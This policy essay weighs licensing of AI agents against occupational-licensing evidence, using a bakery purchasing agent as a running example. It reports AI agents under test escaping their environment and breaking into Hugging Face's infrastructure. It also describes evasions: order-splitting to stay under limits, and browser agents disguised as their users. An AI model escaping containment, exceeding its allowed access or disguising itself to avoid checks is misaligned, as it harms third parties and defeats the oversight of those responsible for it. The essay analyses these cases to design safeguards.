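In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2019), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing raises wages in an occupation by 15% and cuts employment in it by 29%. Customers seemed to value the licensed service more, and this made up for about 80% of the higher prices they paid. Overall, workers and customers lost the equivalent of 12% of the value the occupation created.

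Licensing's effect on quality varies. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that licensing American midwives in the early twentieth century cut maternal deaths by about 7%. Kleiner and colleagues studied a much later change, when some states let nurse practitioners do more without a doctor. They found that stricter rules raised the price of a child's check-up by 3% to 16%, with no sign of fewer infant deaths or lower malpractice premiums. Guha and colleagues cite this study as evidence that gains shrink as requirements get stricter. A first licence that excludes dangerous amateurs may therefore do more good than later, stricter requirements.

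The evidence from online markets is closest to the bakery's case. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied a platform for home repairs. Customers paid attention to prices and reviews but hardly any to licences. Stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. Reviews are less useful for agents, because a baker who doesn't know that her agent overpaid may give it five stars.

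Suppose a licence raised the price of the bakery's agent by 15%, from $600 to $690 a year. If the agent ordered 400 sacks of flour instead of 40, at $20 a sack, the bakery would have $7,200 of flour it did not want. If the wholesaler took none of it back, the licence would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of such an order by 1.25 percentage points. The cut would have to be larger if the bakery could return some of the flour.

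These studies are a poor guide to how licensing would affect the number of agents. Licensing cuts employment largely because each worker has to train and pass exams, whereas one assessment can cover 10,000 copies of an agent. Customers would be unlikely to run short of agents, but they might have fewer providers to choose from, and one provider's mistake would then affect more customers at once.

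Existing licences could also be an obstacle for agents. Guha and colleagues cite research finding that doctors' lobbying makes a state more likely to license health occupations. Lawyers and brokers might similarly support a licence that agents in their field could never obtain. Members of a profession who sit on the licensing body should not set the standard for software that competes with them.

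### Agents on open models, in browsers and abroad

The value of licensing depends heavily on how many agents it covers. Suppose agents cause $400 million of losses a year, and licensing halves the losses from the agents it covers. If the covered agents cause 90% of the losses, licensing prevents $180 million, more than the $145 million cost of the larger licensing body above. If they cause only 60%, it prevents $120 million, which is less than the scheme costs.

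**Agents on open-weight models.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it. Wheeler expects "pirate AI", by analogy with pirate radio. The FCC once shut down a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Its inspectors find such stations by driving around with equipment that locates the radio signal, but an agent running on someone's own computer gives off no such signal. Wheeler wrote in early 2024, and open models have improved a great deal since.

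He was considering models, though, and a model can do harm without dealing with any business. A purchasing agent has to place an order and pay for it, so the wholesaler and the bank can both ask for a licence. These checks would also catch the baker's home-made agent, perhaps unnecessarily. The law could exempt people who run an agent for themselves below a modest spending limit, but leave them liable for what it buys.

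Any such limit would invite evasion. When the US banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just below the limit. If agents needed a licence only for orders above $500, a provider could split a $1,900 order into four. The limit should therefore apply to the total value of orders over a day or a week.

A browser agent could escape licensing by passing for its user, because a platform that mistakes it for a person will not ask for a licence. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its Comet browser shopped on customers' accounts while disguising the activity as ordinary browsing. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user should have the same permissions as the user. The provider of such an agent is easier to find than the agent. A regulator could require a known company like Perplexity to make its agents identify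 themselves, but that would not help with a browser agent that someone built at home.

**Foreign agents.** Guha and colleagues expect governments to find it particularly difficult to stop unlicensed AI from abroad. Governments have had so much trouble controlling software exports that they now concentrate on hardware. Foreign purchasing agents would be easier to control, because a duty on domestic businesses to refuse unlicensed agents would also apply to orders from abroad. But that duty would not stop a foreign agent that sends fraudulent emails or probes a company's network, because such an agent doesn't need anyone to accept an order.

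A licence therefore works best on agents whose operators want to trade openly, and these agents are probably already safer than average. It can still prevent a lot of harm if most losses come from ordinary mistakes by commercial products, but it will do little if they come mainly from fraud.

### What would a licence have changed at Hugging Face?

OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026, so a deployment licence would not have covered them. A registry check would not have stopped them either, since intruders do not present credentials.

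*Frontier AI Regulation* had described the gap three years earlier. Developers use new models internally and test them on a small scale before wide release, so a model can have a significant effect or be stolen before a deployment licence applies. The paper proposed a second licence, for development, which could require good security, a risk assessment before each training run and a register of incidents. There are precedents. Experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs must register and accept inspections. California's driverless-car permits also cover testing on public roads.

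A testing licence that required only an isolated environment might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI could have believed it complied. A more useful licence would have required an outside team to try to escape the environment before the tests began. It could also have limited the number of agents running at once and required an automatic stop when any of them contacted an unapproved address. A duty to report an escape within hours would have helped potential victims protect themselves.

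The usual objections to licensing are weaker here because only a few companies test agents this capable, so a regulator would have few applicants, and they could afford the cost. The main difficulty is detecting unapproved use, because outsiders can't see what a company runs on its own computers. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved internal use among the main challenges for its scheme, and recommends stronger protection for employees who report it.

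Deployment licences could also give the licensing body some influence over how developers test agents. If safe testing were a condition of selling agents, the body could restrict a developer's commercial products after an agent escaped from a test. Restricting existing products would harm customers who had nothing to do with the test, so the body might prefer to block new ones until the developer had fixed its test environment.

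### Proving that you are not an agent

If platforms must keep out unlicensed agents, they will have to challenge some people too. Suppose undeclared agents make 100 of every 1,000 purchases on a marketplace, and its software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of human buyers. The marketplace would then challenge 90 agents and 18 people, so one in six of those challenged would be human. With a million purchases a day, it would challenge 18,000 people.

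These mistakes would probably affect some groups more than others. Guha and colleagues note that tools for detecting AI-written text have proved inaccurate and biased against non-native English speakers. Tools that look for automated clicks could make similar mistakes about disabled people who use software to control a browser.

Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a gentler method in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A trusted issuer would confirm once that someone is a real person and give them a digital credential, which they could use to show websites that they are human without revealing who they are. This would be quicker than solving puzzles and more private than showing a passport. But people without the right documents might not get a credential, and an owner could hand theirs to an agent. A website could not tell from the credential whether the person or the agent was using it.

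A platform could avoid most of these checks by looking at the action instead. It could let anyone, human or agent, buy $50 of paper bags, but ask the account holder to confirm a $1,900 order on their phone. This would also stop some bad orders by licensed agents.

### Narrower designs

Guha and colleagues advise policymakers to ask first whether a harm needs a rule about AI. In their example, closer supervision of the laboratories that make genetic material may prevent biological weapons better than restrictions on language models. Similarly, a $2,000 limit on the bakery agent's payment card would stop a $20,000 order whether or not the agent had a licence. Where such measures are not enough, policymakers have several options short of licensing every agent.

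| Design | Main advantage | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| License only high-risk actions | Few applicants, and a test that fits the action | Small losses that add up over many orders |
| Register all commercial providers | Cheap, and gives victims someone to sue | Incompetent providers that fill in the form correctly |
| Require reports of serious incidents | Shows which new dangers need a rule | Failures that the provider hides or never notices |
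| Rely on liability | Needs no approval in advance, and can cover testing | Losses too small to sue over, and owners who can't pay |

A licence for high-risk actions might cover moving large sums, taking on debt or ordering dangerous materials. The same agent could compare flour prices without a licence and need one only to borrow money. The FCA's authorisation already works this way in the UK. This approach answers much of the objection about cost, because fewer providers would have to apply, and it is closer to the original case for licensing only the most dangerous activities. The licensing body would still have to watch for products that reach a high-risk action through a series of harmless-looking steps.

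Registration has a mixed record. The clinical trials in the table above show that companies ignore a register when nobody punishes them. But hedge funds misreported less after they had to register, according to research that Guha and colleagues cite. A register also makes incident reports more useful, because officials can tell whether three complaints concern one product or three. Guha and colleagues recommend incident reporting partly because a government can run it without many technical experts. The reporting would have to cover near misses and internal tests to warn of another escape like the one in July.

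Liability covers some agents that a licence would not. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over agents that were never on sale, and a supplier could sue a baker who built her own agent. But liability applies only after the harm, and the victim must first identify the agent's owner. A provider that can't pay damages also has less reason to be careful, so registration would work better with a bond or compulsory insurance.
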